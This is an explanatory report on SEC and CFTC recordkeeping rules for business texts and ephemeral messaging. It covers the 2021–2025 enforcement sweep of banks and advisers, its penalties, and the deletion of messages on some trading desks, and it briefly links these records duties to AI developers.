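# Off-Channel and Ephemeral Business Messaging: Enforcement, Guidance and the Case of AI Developers

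## Business messages, records and the duties to keep them

An off-channel communication is a business message that an employee sends through an app, account or device that the firm has not approved and does not record. Ephemeral messaging automatically deletes messages once the recipient has read them or after a set time. Both became a legal problem when work conversations moved from email to phones. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversee the securities and derivatives markets respectively, began investigating texting at the firms they regulate in 2021. Briz and Kernisky's *The Off-Channel Communications Sweep May Be Going Offline* (March 2025) reports that the two agencies had by then charged more than 100 entities, with civil penalties totaling over $3 billion.

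Over the same years, the Justice Department told companies in every industry how prosecutors would judge their handling of disappearing messages. In 2026 the SEC disavowed its cases and put narrower rules on its agenda. This history bears on the newer question of whether AI developers should have to keep the messages in which they decide how to handle a risk from their models. The financial rules are probably the most detailed precedent for requiring a company to keep its staff's everyday messages.

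### Two different problems

People often run off-channel and ephemeral messages together, partly because the same apps serve for both. Stark, Druehl and DeNault, in *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications*, name iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal as the kind of app in the SEC's cases. But a message can easily be one without being the other. A broker who texts a client over WhatsApp from a private phone may leave that text sitting on two handsets for years, while the firm holds no copy and has no way to search for one. Conversely, a company can approve a chat tool, run it on its own accounts and set it to erase everything after a day. Nothing about that is off-channel, and by the next evening nothing is left. (A Signal message with a timer, sent about business from a private phone, is both.)

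The record of the WhatsApp text exists but the company doesn't hold it, though an investigator who collects the phones may still recover it. With the approved tool, the record is gone because of a setting the company chose. Neither practice is unlawful in itself; that depends on whether a rule requires the company to keep the messages. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crackdown on ‘Off-Channel’ Communications* (2024) explains that financial firms break no law by texting, but do commit a breach if they fail to keep copies that a rule requires.

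### Three mechanisms

Three separate legal mechanisms bear on a company's messages, and they come into play at different times.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | What it covers | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention rule | Being in a regulated line of business; no dispute is necessary | The kinds of record that the rule lists, for a stated period | Civil penalties and promised reforms, even if nobody ever needed the missing message |
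| Preservation duty | A lawsuit or investigation that the company reasonably expects | Anything relevant to that dispute, in any medium, while the dispute lasts | Court sanctions for lost evidence; prosecution if someone destroyed it to obstruct the case |
| Prosecutor's credit for a good compliance program | A criminal investigation of the company | The company's general handling of business messages, with no list and no fixed period | Less leniency: perhaps a charge, a larger fine or an outside monitor that a better program would have averted |

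A retention rule requires firms to keep records before anyone knows which ones will matter. A broker-dealer that fails to keep a covered text has therefore broken the rule even if no customer complained and no investigator asked for it.

The duty to preserve evidence applies to companies in any industry and begins when a lawsuit or investigation becomes reasonably foreseeable. The company must then stop deleting anything that might be relevant, usually by sending staff a notice called a legal hold and switching off automatic deletion. Before then, it may delete its messages unless a retention rule forbids it. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve, so losing a message before the duty began is not spoliation, even if the message would have been useful.

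When the Justice Department investigates a company for a crime, prosecutors consider how well its compliance program worked. The Criminal Division's guidance to them, the *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (ECCP), includes the company's handling of messaging apps in that judgment. The guidance does not impose a duty on companies, and a company commits no offence by letting its managers use disappearing messages, but prosecutors may give it less credit if they later investigate it.

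American law has no general rule that a business must keep its internal chats, so most companies have only the preservation duty and the hope of credit to consider. Much like a carmaker or a supermarket chain, an AI developer must keep tax and payroll records and any particular documents a statute names. But unlike a financial firm, it could set its chat tool to erase every message after 24 hours, including arguments about safety, and would ordinarily break no rule as long as it foresaw no lawsuit or investigation.

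### The broker-dealer rule

Since 1939, the SEC has required broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to make and keep records. The SEC's *Commission Guidance to Broker-Dealers on the Use of Electronic Storage Media* (2001) explains that the preserved records matter because they are "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with the securities laws, including the rules against fraud. Rule 17a-3 lists records that a firm must create, such as order tickets, ledgers and trade confirmations. Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form the firm must keep those records and certain others, including its correspondence.

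The eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, contains the current text of Rule 17a-4, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. The rule applies to registered broker-dealers, to members of a national securities exchange who deal directly with non-members, and to dealers in security-based swaps if they are also registered broker-dealers. Paragraph (b)(4), the part relevant to texting, requires a firm to preserve the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all communications it sends, together with any approvals of them, if they relate to its "business as such". The paragraph exempts no medium and expressly includes inter-office memoranda and communications, so it covers messages between colleagues as well as letters to clients.

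The firm must keep these communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Some core records, such as ledgers, must be kept for six years. An electronic system must either keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which someone could re-create any altered or deleted record, or hold the records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase. It must also verify automatically that its storage process is complete and accurate, and have a backup or equivalent. When SEC staff ask for a record, the firm must promptly produce a legible and complete copy. A disappearing-message app could meet these requirements only if other software copied each message before it disappeared.

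These conditions grew out of older ones for paper. In 1939 the SEC had firms keep paper for the first two years and microfilm after that. In 1970 it allowed microfilm from the first day, in 1993 its staff accepted optical disks, and in 1997 it opened the rule to any electronic medium that met the conditions. The industry had asked for disks to save money. Its trade association estimated that they would save a medium-sized firm $250,000 a year and a large one $1.6 million. These changes all concerned where a firm could store its records and did not make it easier to tell which messages were records.

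### "Business as such"

Whether a message must be kept depends on the phrase "business as such," which nobody has properly defined. The same phrase limits the firm's duty to keep bills, financial statements and written agreements. It causes little trouble there because invoices are easy to classify, but chat messages are harder. The phrase most naturally covers what the firm does as a broker or dealer and excludes what it does as an employer, tenant or buyer of everyday goods, though the rule does not spell this out. The rule's only clarification, in paragraph (m)(5), is that the phrase includes security-based swap activity, which does not settle what else it covers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, collects official interpretations and prints them beneath the relevant paragraphs, but its *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*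 (2025) has none under (b)(4).

Even the age of the phrase is uncertain. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's note on the SEC's plans to narrow its rules, dates it to 1961 without a citation. That may well be right, but it would put the phrase 22 years after the rule, and the short history of the rule in the SEC's 2001 guidance, which is about storage, mentions no amendment between 1939 and 1970. The eCFR cites a December 1948 Federal Register notice as the rule's source. Without the 1948 wording to compare, 1961 is best treated as Sidley's unconfirmed date. Whatever the date, the drafters presumably had letters and memos in mind.

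The SEC came closest to explaining this in October 2001, in *Books and Records Requirements for Brokers and Dealers*, the release that amended the rules on customer complaints and several other kinds of record. The Commission wrote that "the content and audience of the message determine whether a copy must be preserved", whether the sender used paper or an electronic channel. A firm therefore cannot escape the rule by changing apps, because words that the rule would have covered in a memo are also covered in a WhatsApp text.

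It does not settle much else. Applying the "content" test still requires knowing what "business as such" means. It is also unclear how "audience" matters, since the rule covers messages between colleagues as well as messages to clients. Sidley concludes that the SEC has otherwise given no meaningful guidelines on the phrase "business as such", and the gap in FINRA's collection supports that. So for at least two decades firms knew that the medium was irrelevant but had to guess which content the rule covered.

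### The adviser rule

Investment advisers, firms paid to advise on or manage investments, come under Rule 204-2 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The current text, in the eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, applies to every adviser that has registered with the SEC or ought to have. For messages the SEC took a different approach here. Instead of one general phrase, paragraph (a)(7) has a list of subjects, and the adviser must keep the written communications it sends or receives that relate to:

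- any recommendation or advice, whether the adviser has given it or only proposes to;
- any receipt, payment or delivery of funds or securities;
- the placing or execution of an order to buy or sell a security;
- the performance or rate of return of managed accounts, portfolios or securities recommendations (including results from a predecessor firm).

A written message on any other subject falls outside the paragraph, though another part of the rule may cover it. Briz and Kernisky describe the adviser requirements as similar to the broker-dealer ones but narrower, and they are clearly right about subject matter. The retention period, however, is longer. An adviser must keep each record for at least five years from the end of the fiscal year in which it made the last entry, with the first two years in an appropriate office of its own. The storage requirements are less strict than those for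 broker-dealers. An adviser must index its records, store a duplicate separately, guard against loss and alteration, and limit access, but it does not need an audit trail or an unerasable format.

The broker-dealer rule mentions inter-office communications but the adviser paragraph does not, so one could argue that a note between colleagues is not something the adviser "sent" or "received". But the adviser paragraph also covers advice an adviser *proposes* to give, which supports the opposite reading because such proposals mostly circulate inside the firm. Greenberg Traurig reads both rules as covering certain business messages among staff. That seems the safer reading for an adviser to follow, but a drafter who wanted to cover internal discussion would do better to mention it explicitly, as the broker-dealer rule does.

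### The CFTC's rules

The CFTC spreads its recordkeeping requirements over several regulations, and Regulation 1.31 sets the retention period and form of records for all of them. According to the eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production*, a firm must keep most records for at least five years from creation, and records of any oral communications it must record for at least one year. It must keep records of a swap (a contract in which two parties exchange payments tied to, for example, an interest rate) for the life of the swap plus five years, except for pre-trade messages, which it must keep only for the ordinary five years from creation.

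Regulation 1.31 does not require a particular storage technology. Electronic systems must ensure that records are authentic and reliable. The firm must keep an inventory of those systems, hold electronic records readily accessible for the whole retention period, and keep the data that show how and when someone created or modified each record. The Justice Department may inspect the records, as may the regulator, a provision with no counterpart in the two SEC rules.

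Regulation 1.35 covers the futures side of the industry. The version that the CFTC adopted in December 2015 has tiers:

- Futures commission merchants (which take customers' orders and hold their money), retail foreign exchange dealers, and introducing brokers with more than $5 million in revenue from that activity over three years must keep both oral and written communications about quotes, bids, offers, instructions, trading and prices that lead to a transaction.
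- Smaller introducing brokers, and exchange members registered as, for example, commodity trading advisors or swap dealers, must keep the written ones only.
- Floor brokers who are exchange members must keep the written ones, and the oral ones when they trade for somebody else.
- Exchange members with no need to register, often farm or energy businesses hedging their own risks, must keep records of their transactions but no pre-trade messages, and their records need not include SMS or MMS texts.

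The last tier departs from the SEC's principle that the medium does not matter. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, who voted for the 2015 rule, pointed out that it exempted ordinary text messages but covered internet-based ones, such as those between iPhones, and called the outcome "puzzling and not technologically neutral". The exemption followed practical objections to a 2012 version of the regulation, which required firms to keep pre-trade communications in a form "identifiable and searchable by transaction". Exchange members said that nobody had the technology to do this with texts. In 2015 the CFTC stopped requiring that form for pre-trade messages, though firms must still be able to find a particular record promptly.

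Swap dealers, and the other large traders that the CFTC classes as major swap participants, have the heaviest recordkeeping duties. Under Regulation 23.201, in the eCFR's *Reporting, Recordkeeping, and Daily Trading Records Requirements for Swap Dealers* (2012), they must keep full and systematic records of all their swaps activities. Regulation 23.202 also requires them to keep every oral and written communication about quotes, solicitations, bids, offers, instructions, trading and prices that leads to a swap. It lists the media covered, including telephone, fax, instant messaging, chat rooms, mobile devices and "other digital or electronic media". The records must be good enough to reconstruct each trade, with quotations timed to the nearest minute.

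The test in these trading rules covers only messages that *lead to* a trade, so it looks narrower than "business as such". In practice, a firm probably couldn't use the difference. When a trader types a price, nobody yet knows whether a trade will follow, so the firm has to capture the message and could only discard it afterwards.

Regulation 23.201 also covers more than trading records. A swap dealer must keep the minutes of its board and relevant committees, with the handouts and presentations, and its audit, risk management and compliance reports, with management's responses. It must also log every complaint, defined to include an informal "concern" in any format about trading conduct. These provisions come closer to requiring a firm to record how it governs itself than anything in the two SEC message paragraphs, but they don't require it to keep the messages in which people argued before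 a meeting.

### The duty to supervise

A firm that loses a covered text has breached a retention rule. It must also reasonably supervise its staff to prevent and detect breaches of the securities laws, and the SEC can charge a failure to do so as a separate violation. The SEC did not bring this charge in every off-channel case, but Briz and Kernisky report it in some of the 2024 cases. Stark and colleagues write that in the 26 settlements of August 2024, the SEC stressed that partners, managing directors and other senior people had exchanged off-channel messages with colleagues, including juniors they were supposed to supervise, and that firms had not followed or enforced their own policies.

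A written ban on texting is therefore not much of a defence. According to Greenberg Traurig, Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said in October 2023 that many of the charged firms had appropriate policies but had allegedly failed to implement and monitor them. It is less clear what would have been enough. The word "reasonably" must leave some room, and one stray text hardly proves that nobody was supervising, although the firm may still be in breach for not keeping it. Greenberg Traurig suggests training, regular testing, firm-issued phones and blocks on unmonitored apps, but warns that state privacy law and resentful employees may hinder these measures.

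### Five texts

Suppose two brokers at the same firm exchange five texts on their private phones. The first gives the price at which the firm would sell a corporate bond, the second proposes lunch, the third passes on a client's complaint, the fourth is a remark about a colleague, and the fifth suggests that clients should sell their bank shares before Thursday. The table classifies the texts under the broker-dealer rule, and then under the adviser rule as if the same two people worked for an investment adviser. The classifications apply the text of the rules; no regulator has published official classifications of these examples.

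| Text | Broker-dealer rule | Adviser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price quote | Keep | Doubtful |
| Lunch plan | No duty | No duty |
| Client's complaint | Keep | Doubtful |
| Remark on a colleague | Doubtful | Probably no duty |
| Trade idea | Keep | Keep |

The quote is plainly part of the broker-dealer's business. For an adviser, paragraph (a)(7) covers the quote if it belongs to an order or to advice that the adviser is preparing, but probably not if someone was just watching the market.

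The broker-dealer rule almost certainly covers the complaint, because any customer grievance about the firm's service concerns its business. An adviser has to check whether the subject of the complaint is on the list. Bad advice and missing money are on it, but unreturned calls are not.

Messages about a colleague are the hard case for a broker-dealer. A joke about his haircut is unrelated to the firm's business, but a remark that he hides his losing trades is closely related to it, and an examiner would want to read it. A remark like "he's not coping" is harder to classify because it might be gossip or the first written sign that a trading desk is in trouble. The adviser rule covers even a serious remark only if it concerns advice, money, orders or performance figures. An adviser would therefore have to keep a message accusing a colleague of inventing his returns.

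The trade idea counts for both firms because it is a proposed recommendation, though the adviser could still make the argument about internal messages, which may not succeed. If the sender had meant only his own savings, it would be doubtful whether the message counted under either rule.

No large firm can have people sort messages this way one at a time, and senders will rarely stop to do it. The workable course, roughly what Greenberg Traurig recommends, is to capture everything on approved channels and keep business off the others, which means archiving messages about lunch plans too.

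## From email fines to the first sweep of the banks, 2002–2022

### Email on backup tapes

In December 2002 the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and NASD (the brokerage self-regulator that later became part of FINRA) jointly fined five firms for failing to keep their email (SEC, 2002). Deutsche Bank Securities, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and U.S. Bancorp Piper Jaffray each paid $1.65 million, $8.25 million in all, without admitting or denying the findings. The lapses ran from 1999 to at least 2001.

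Most of these failures came from poor record-keeping. Some firms copied email to backup tapes for disaster recovery, then overwrote the tapes, often within a year. Some relied on employees to save messages to their own computers but had no way to ensure they did, and sometimes erased the hard drives of people who left. Surviving email was often stored in no particular order on tapes and old computers. Each firm had 90 days to report that it had set up a proper system.

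The regulators found these gaps while investigating other matters. Government Technology reported that the inquiry followed the discovery of emails in which research analysts disparaged a stock they were promoting in public, allegedly to win investment-banking business. Merrill Lynch had recently paid $100 million after the New York attorney general's office found incriminating emails from its former internet analyst. The episode is still a good argument for keeping casual messages, because nobody could have learned from the published research that its author didn't believe it.

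The fines confirmed existing law that email counts as a record. *Broker Dealer Regulations Concerning E Mail*, a law firm's note from about the same time, called the firms' troubles surprising because the SEC had specifically stated more than five years earlier that brokers must keep business email for three years.

### The move to phones

A firm can archive all its email because every message passes through a server it controls. Texts between private phones bypass that server, and some apps also encrypt messages so only the people in the conversation can read them. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.*, a settled order from September 2022, says that the bank might not have been able to monitor its traders' Signal messages even if it had known about them.

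Banks mostly responded with a ban. Goldman Sachs told its staff not to use personal texts or chat apps for business and had them attest each year that they were complying. But according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC* (2022), it had no system for checking whether supervisors were following the policy. Bank of America began issuing phones with approved messaging to some traders in 2020, but they kept using their own phones.

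Remote work during the pandemic doesn't fully explain the banks' off-channel messaging, because the practice began years earlier. The CFTC traced it at JPMorgan back to July 2015, and on one Bank of America trading desk to a group text chat that began around the fall of that year. Christy Goldsmith Romero, then a CFTC commissioner, pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable* (2022) that much of the conduct came before the pandemic. Working from home may well have made the habit worse, but the SEC's figures for Goldman Sachs don't show whether it did, because they give only one rough total for January 2018 to September 2021.

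### JPMorgan, December 2021

CFTC staff were investigating some of JPMorgan's trading and had subpoenaed the bank's communications. They then learned from messages supplied by a third party that JPMorgan traders had been using personal texts and WhatsApp. The subpoenas covered some of those messages. When the staff raised this, the CFTC (2021) reported, the bank told them it knew the practice was widespread and longstanding.

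On December 17, 2021, JPMorgan settled with both agencies for $200 million, paying $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC. The SEC's case covered January 2018 to November 2020, and the CFTC's went back to at least July 2015. The CFTC said thousands of business messages were lost. Neither agency's announcement gives the number of employees involved, but the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) describes the failures as firm-wide and says the bank had preserved none of the off-channel messages.

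The practice was open inside the bank. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job included enforcing the ban, texted about business from their own phones. The SEC could therefore charge the bank with failing to supervise its employees as well as failing to keep records, and the bank could not easily blame a few disobedient traders.

Unlike the five firms of 2002, JPMorgan also admitted both the facts and breaking the law. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SRZ Securities Enforcement Quarterly* (2022) explains that the SEC planned to keep settling most cases without admissions, but to seek them where the public interest called for "heightened accountability". Sanjay Wadhwa, the SEC's deputy director of enforcement, referred to the JPMorgan settlement when he repeated this policy. The penalties were about 120 times what each of the 2002 firms had paid over its email, and Financial Planning's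 *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines* called them unusually stiff for record-keeping violations.

In the announcement, the SEC said it had opened more investigations of record-keeping at financial firms and gave an email address where firms could report themselves.

### How the sweep worked

SEC staff had in fact begun the wider inquiry in September 2021, three months before JPMorgan settled. They called it a "risk-based initiative", meaning that they picked an area of likely trouble and did not wait for a complaint. The Goldman Sachs order is the clearest guide to how it went:

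1. The staff asked the firm for off-channel messages from a sample of its people, in this case about 30 senior employees of the brokerage business.
2. The firm gathered the messages from those employees' personal phones. At this stage the SEC left it to the companies to review them; according to a press report quoted in Securities Docket's *Daily Update*, the agency later started going through thousands of messages itself when it turned to investment advisers.
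3. The staff found that every one of the 30 had sent or received at least some off-channel messages. Together they accounted for tens of thousands, exchanged with colleagues, customers and other people in the industry.
4. From this the SEC concluded that the failure was firm-wide and reached every level of seniority.
5. Goldman Sachs offered to settle, admitted the facts, and accepted an order that the SEC published on the same day as those against the other firms.

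The CFTC (2022) said its staff had noticed the texting at several of the banks while investigating particular trades, much as they had at JPMorgan. But its orders against Bank of America and Nomura also rely on reviews of 30 employees' devices at each bank, which found that the "vast majority" of the 30 had broken the bank's messaging policy.

The settlement terms varied little between firms. The SEC censured (formally reprimanded) each firm that settled with it, ordered the firm not to break the rules again and imposed a penalty. Each firm also agreed to hire a compliance consultant. Goldman Sachs had to hire its consultant within 30 days at its own expense, and could not dismiss the consultant without written approval from the SEC staff.

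The consultant had 90 days to review the firm's policies, training, surveillance and technology, including whether staff were likely to use the approved apps. The training review had to ensure that employees certified their compliance in writing every quarter. Goldman Sachs had previously asked them to do so once a year. The consultant also had to examine how the firm had punished offenders, and whether it had been consistent across seniority levels and business lines. Goldman Sachs then had another 90 days to adopt the recommendations. It could propose an alternative to any it thought impractical, but if they couldn't agree, the consultant's view prevailed.

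These reports are confidential with a few exceptions, such as a court order, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the reforms worked. Some of the discipline became public. Finance Magnates' *Morgan Stanley Fines Employees Up to $1M for Messaging Breaches* reported that the bank had fined staff from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million.

### What thirty phones can show

Thirty phones were enough for the legal case, because a firm breaches the rule by failing to keep a single covered message and the staff had found far more than one. The sample also ruled out the most obvious defence, that the texting was confined to a single desk. Because each message has somebody at the other end, the sample also provided direct evidence about people outside it, without extrapolation. The 30 Nomura employees' messages revealed that hundreds more employees had been doing business the same way,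 according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Nomura Global Financial Products Inc.* (2022).

The sample is weaker as an estimate of how common the practice was. If one in ten senior bankers at Goldman Sachs had never texted about work, a random sample of 30 would still miss all of them about 4% of the time (0.9^30), so a result of 30 out of 30 suggests a true share of roughly nine in ten or more. But this holds only for a random sample, which the SEC does not describe its sample as being, and only for the group from which the names came. Senior bankers with many clients probably text more than junior analysts or back-office staff, so 30 of them can't give a rate for the whole firm.

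The result also includes anyone who engaged in "at least some level" of off-channel messaging, so it groups someone who sent a single text with the trading desk head who texted with more than 90 business contacts.

It is even harder to tell how many of the messages the firm had to keep. The SEC attributes "thousands" of off-channel business messages to one Goldman Sachs managing director, and then "tens of thousands" of off-channel texts to what seems to be the same person. It says those texts concerned the firm's business "among other things", so some may have been personal. The CFTC, whose rules cover narrower classes of message, wrote only that each institution had lost "hundreds if not thousands" of business communications. Counts taken from phones also miss any messages that the owners had deleted.

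### September 2022

On September 27, 2022, the SEC and the CFTC announced their settlements together. The SEC (2022) charged 16 firms, which agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion. The CFTC's orders covered 11 institutions and totaled $711 million. Both agencies' cases involved the same 11 financial groups, but the SEC's count was higher because it listed some affiliates separately. Fifteen of the SEC's 16 firms were broker-dealers. The other was DWS Investment Management Americas, an investment adviser affiliated with Deutsche Bank. The SEC covered the adviser and the bank's brokerage in a single order.

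| Group | SEC ($ million) | CFTC ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 125 | 100 | 225 |
| Barclays, Citi, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS (each) | 125 | 75 | 200 |
| Nomura | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Jefferies | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | 10 | 6 | 16 |

ThinkAdvisor put the running total at $2.01 billion, including JPMorgan's $200 million. Seven of the banks each paid the same amount as JPMorgan, split the same way between the agencies. Eight banks are very unlikely to have mishandled their texts to the same degree, so the $200 million looks more like a standard penalty for a large bank than a measure of the messages each one lost.

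### The desks that deleted

Most of the findings concern banks' failure to capture messages, regardless of what employees later did with them. The CFTC also found that traders at Bank of America and Nomura had deliberately destroyed messages.

At Bank of America, the head of a swaps trading desk routinely told subordinates to delete messages from their personal phones. One trader wrote to a colleague in December 2020 that the desk used WhatsApp constantly and regularly deleted the conversations. In late February 2021 the desk head phoned an outside broker and asked him to delete their messages and to have a co-worker delete some too. The broker deleted his. In early March the desk head told a broker at a second firm to do the same and moved his own traders to a group chat on Signal. On his instructions, one of the traders set the chat to erase everything after a day. Bank of America knew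 by then that the CFTC was investigating some of the desk's trading.

In May 2021 CFTC staff told the bank they wanted to speak to the desk head about off-channel messages. He turned off the timer and began telling his traders to use approved channels, but the group sent about 250 more messages on Signal before closing the chat in August. He kept running the desk until he resigned in 2022.

The CFTC's findings against Nomura are worse. In March 2019 CFTC staff asked several traders to preserve messages on their personal phones. A senior trader, whom the CFTC calls Trader A, deleted WhatsApp messages covered by the request, encouraged others on the desk to do the same, and then falsely testified under oath that he had complied. Some other traders who had received requests also deleted messages.

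Both banks admitted the other facts in their orders but neither admitted nor denied the sections on deletion. Goldsmith Romero wrote that the CFTC was requiring every defendant to admit wrongdoing, and she called the conduct evasive and, in places, obstructive. Her description fits the two desks if the findings are right. But these are her only examples, so the charge of deliberate evasion rests most heavily on facts that the banks did not concede. The SEC found that Goldman Sachs had broken the rule "willfully", but in this part of securities law the word means only that the firm knew what it was doing and does not require intent to hide anything.

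The conduct the banks admitted was serious even without any deletion. In 2018, Bank of America reviewed the messaging of 11 employees and found that a co-head of global rates trading had hundreds of messages on unapproved channels. Nomura told the CFTC in 2019 that the use of such channels was pervasive, and its staff continued to use them until at least September 2021.

### Did the missing texts harm other investigations?

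The regulators' main argument for such large penalties was that missing messages damage other cases. When investigators subpoena a bank, it searches its archives and hands over what it finds. If the traders made their plans on WhatsApp, the reply looks complete and nobody has a reason to ask for more. The agencies therefore can't list the cases they lost, and they know only about those where the messages happened to turn up elsewhere, as they did with JPMorgan. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, pointed to the foreign exchange scandal of 2013 as a case in which traders used unofficial channels to break the law. The analysts' emails of 2002 suggest what an investigator might find when a firm does keep its messages.

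This is a good argument for having a retention rule, but it doesn't show whether these particular breaches did much damage. The agencies' findings vary a lot in how fully they answer that question.

| Case | What the agency found | Which investigation |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, SEC | The staff got evidence late and in some instances never; several investigations suffered | The announcement does not identify them |
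| JPMorgan, CFTC | Texts that the subpoenas covered came to light through a third party | One, into "certain" trading |
| Goldman Sachs, SEC | The firm "likely" deprived the SEC of messages in various investigations | None identified |
| Deutsche Bank, CFTC | The bank did not search off-channel messages when it answered subpoenas | One, into "certain" trading |
| Bank of America, CFTC | The bank was late in producing at least one message that a subpoena covered | Not identified |
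| Nomura, CFTC | Traders deleted messages that they had been asked to preserve | One, including trading in February 2015 |

The wording for JPMorgan is firm, and the bank admitted to the harm. By September 2022 the SEC was using "likely", both for Goldman Sachs and in its announcement about all 16 firms, and one heading in the Goldman Sachs order uses only "potentially". The CFTC describes an inadequate search by Deutsche Bank, which is a real fault in answering a subpoena but doesn't establish that the missing texts contained anything useful. Bank of America's admission is more significant than its single late message suggests. Some employees had routinely deleted their texts, so the bank could not confirm that it had fully answered all the CFTC's earlier subpoenas.

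Only the Nomura order ties destroyed messages to a suspicion about particular trades. The order doesn't name Trader A, but the facts closely match a lawsuit that the CFTC had brought in February 2021. Shome (2021), in *CFTC Charges Nomura Trader for Price Manipulation*, reported that the agency accused John Patrick Gorman III of manipulating the price of a swap, making false statements to investigators and destroying messages. The case ended with a $90,000 penalty for the false statements and a court order dismissing the manipulation claims for good, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC sanctions cover up, dismisses crime*. The deleted messages might have proved manipulation, or there may have been none to prove. Goldsmith Romero wrote that they included incriminating statements about trading, which suggests that the CFTC had learned what at least some of them contained. If so, the evidence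 was not entirely lost, but it still did not lead to a finding of manipulation.

In a later case against JPMorgan, the SEC was able to count the affected investigations, which was easier because the bank knew exactly which archive it had lost. In 2019 the bank discovered that it had accidentally destroyed 47 million messages from the first quarter of 2018 because a vendor had failed to code them properly. About 7,500 employees had sent or received them on ordinary channels such as email and Bloomberg terminals. InvestmentNews' *SEC fines JPMorgan $4 million for deleting electronic communications* reported that the bank was then unable to search the messages for at least 12 regulatory investigations, eight of them the SEC's own. JPMorgan's brokerage business paid the SEC $125 million for the texts, about 31 times the $4 million fine for the lost archive. The difference makes sense if the SEC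 was punishing supervisors for ignoring their own rules rather than setting penalties by the amount of evidence lost.

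## More firms, uneven penalties and dissent, 2023 to January 2025

By the end of 2022 the SEC and the CFTC had settled with most of the biggest banks on Wall Street. Over the next two years they moved on to smaller and more varied firms, with penalties ranging from nothing to $125 million. Commissioners at both agencies began to object in public.

### From large banks to municipal advisors

The August 2023 settlements were still much like the first round. The SEC (2023) charged 11 firms, including Wells Fargo's brokerages, the US brokerages of foreign banks such as BNP Paribas, and two specialist investment banks, Moelis and Houlihan Lokey. In September 2023 it charged regional brokers such as Robert W. Baird and William Blair. The February 2024 group included the brokerage arms of regional banks and of the insurer Northwestern Mutual. In August 2024 the SEC charged large retail brokers,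 including Ameriprise, Edward Jones, LPL and Raymond James, which paid $50 million each.

The investment advisers in these rounds were often affiliates of brokers. In April 2024 Senvest, an advisory firm, agreed to pay $6.5 million to settle with the SEC, Corporate Compliance Insights reported. By the January 2025 round, nine of the 12 firms charged were advisers, including arms of the private equity managers Blackstone, KKR, Apollo, Carlyle and TPG.

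The SEC also charged eight credit rating agencies and, in September 2024, 12 municipal advisors, which advise local governments on matters such as issuing bonds. These firms have their own retention rules. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) explains that a municipal advisor must keep all communications relating to its advisory activities, while a rating agency must keep those about setting, monitoring or changing a rating.

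The table shows the main rounds. Some of the CFTC figures come from a list of cases in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Piper Sandler* (Mersinger, 2024).

| Date | Agency | Firms | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | CFTC | 2 | 45 |
| August 2023 | SEC | 11 | 289 |
| August 2023 | CFTC | 5 | 266 |
| September 2023 | SEC | 10 | 79 |
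| September 2023 | CFTC | 1 | 20 |
| February 2024 | SEC | 16 | 81.25 |
| August 2024 | SEC | 26 | 392.75 |
| September 24, 2024 | SEC | 11 | more than 88 |
| January 2025 | SEC | 12 | 63.1 |

Because the SEC counts affiliates separately, the 16 firms of February 2024 shared only eight penalties.

The January 2025 cases were the last of the sweep, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The SEC announced them a week before the change of administration. It had called the failures "widespread and longstanding" in earlier rounds, but its *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) did not use those words.

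### How the SEC set a penalty

Defense lawyers complained that the SEC was picking its numbers at random. Wadhwa, the deputy director of enforcement, answered them in an April 2024 speech, which the SEC (2024) published. He said the staff assessed each firm individually, and listed what they looked at:

- the firm's size, judged by its revenue from regulated business and its number of registered professionals, so that the penalty would be large enough to deter;
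- how many people had communicated off-channel, and how many messages they had sent;
- what the firm had done to comply, such as adopting useful technology in good time;
- the 40 orders that the SEC had already issued, as a guide only;
- whether the firm had reported itself;
- whether it had cooperated once the staff were investigating.

He said that self-reporting did the most to lower a penalty, and gave the example of a firm that had paid $2.5 million. (Huntington had paid half as much two months before, although Jones Day's *SEC Reaffirms Importance of Self-Reporting and Cooperation* (2024) calls the $2.5 million penalty the smallest to date.) He also conceded that the number of messages affected penalties only loosely, because the staff generally saw samples, not totals.

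Judging by the published figures, firm size seems to have affected the SEC's penalties but not the CFTC's. In August 2023 the SEC fined Wells Fargo $125 million and BNP Paribas $35 million. On the same day the CFTC fined each bank $75 million, which was also what it had charged most of the big banks in 2022.

Other penalties are harder to explain. Four retail brokers paid exactly $50 million each. They are unlikely to have all deserved the same amount, so the SEC was probably using rough brackets. Five months later Blackstone paid $12 million and KKR $11 million, each less than a quarter of what Edward Jones had paid, though both are among the largest private equity managers. The narrower adviser rule may explain some of the gap, since fewer of their texts would have counted as records. Sixteen firms that had settled earlier saw the gap as unequal treatment and later asked the SEC to soften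 their terms, but the SEC refused (Private Equity Law Report, *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off‑Channel Communications*).

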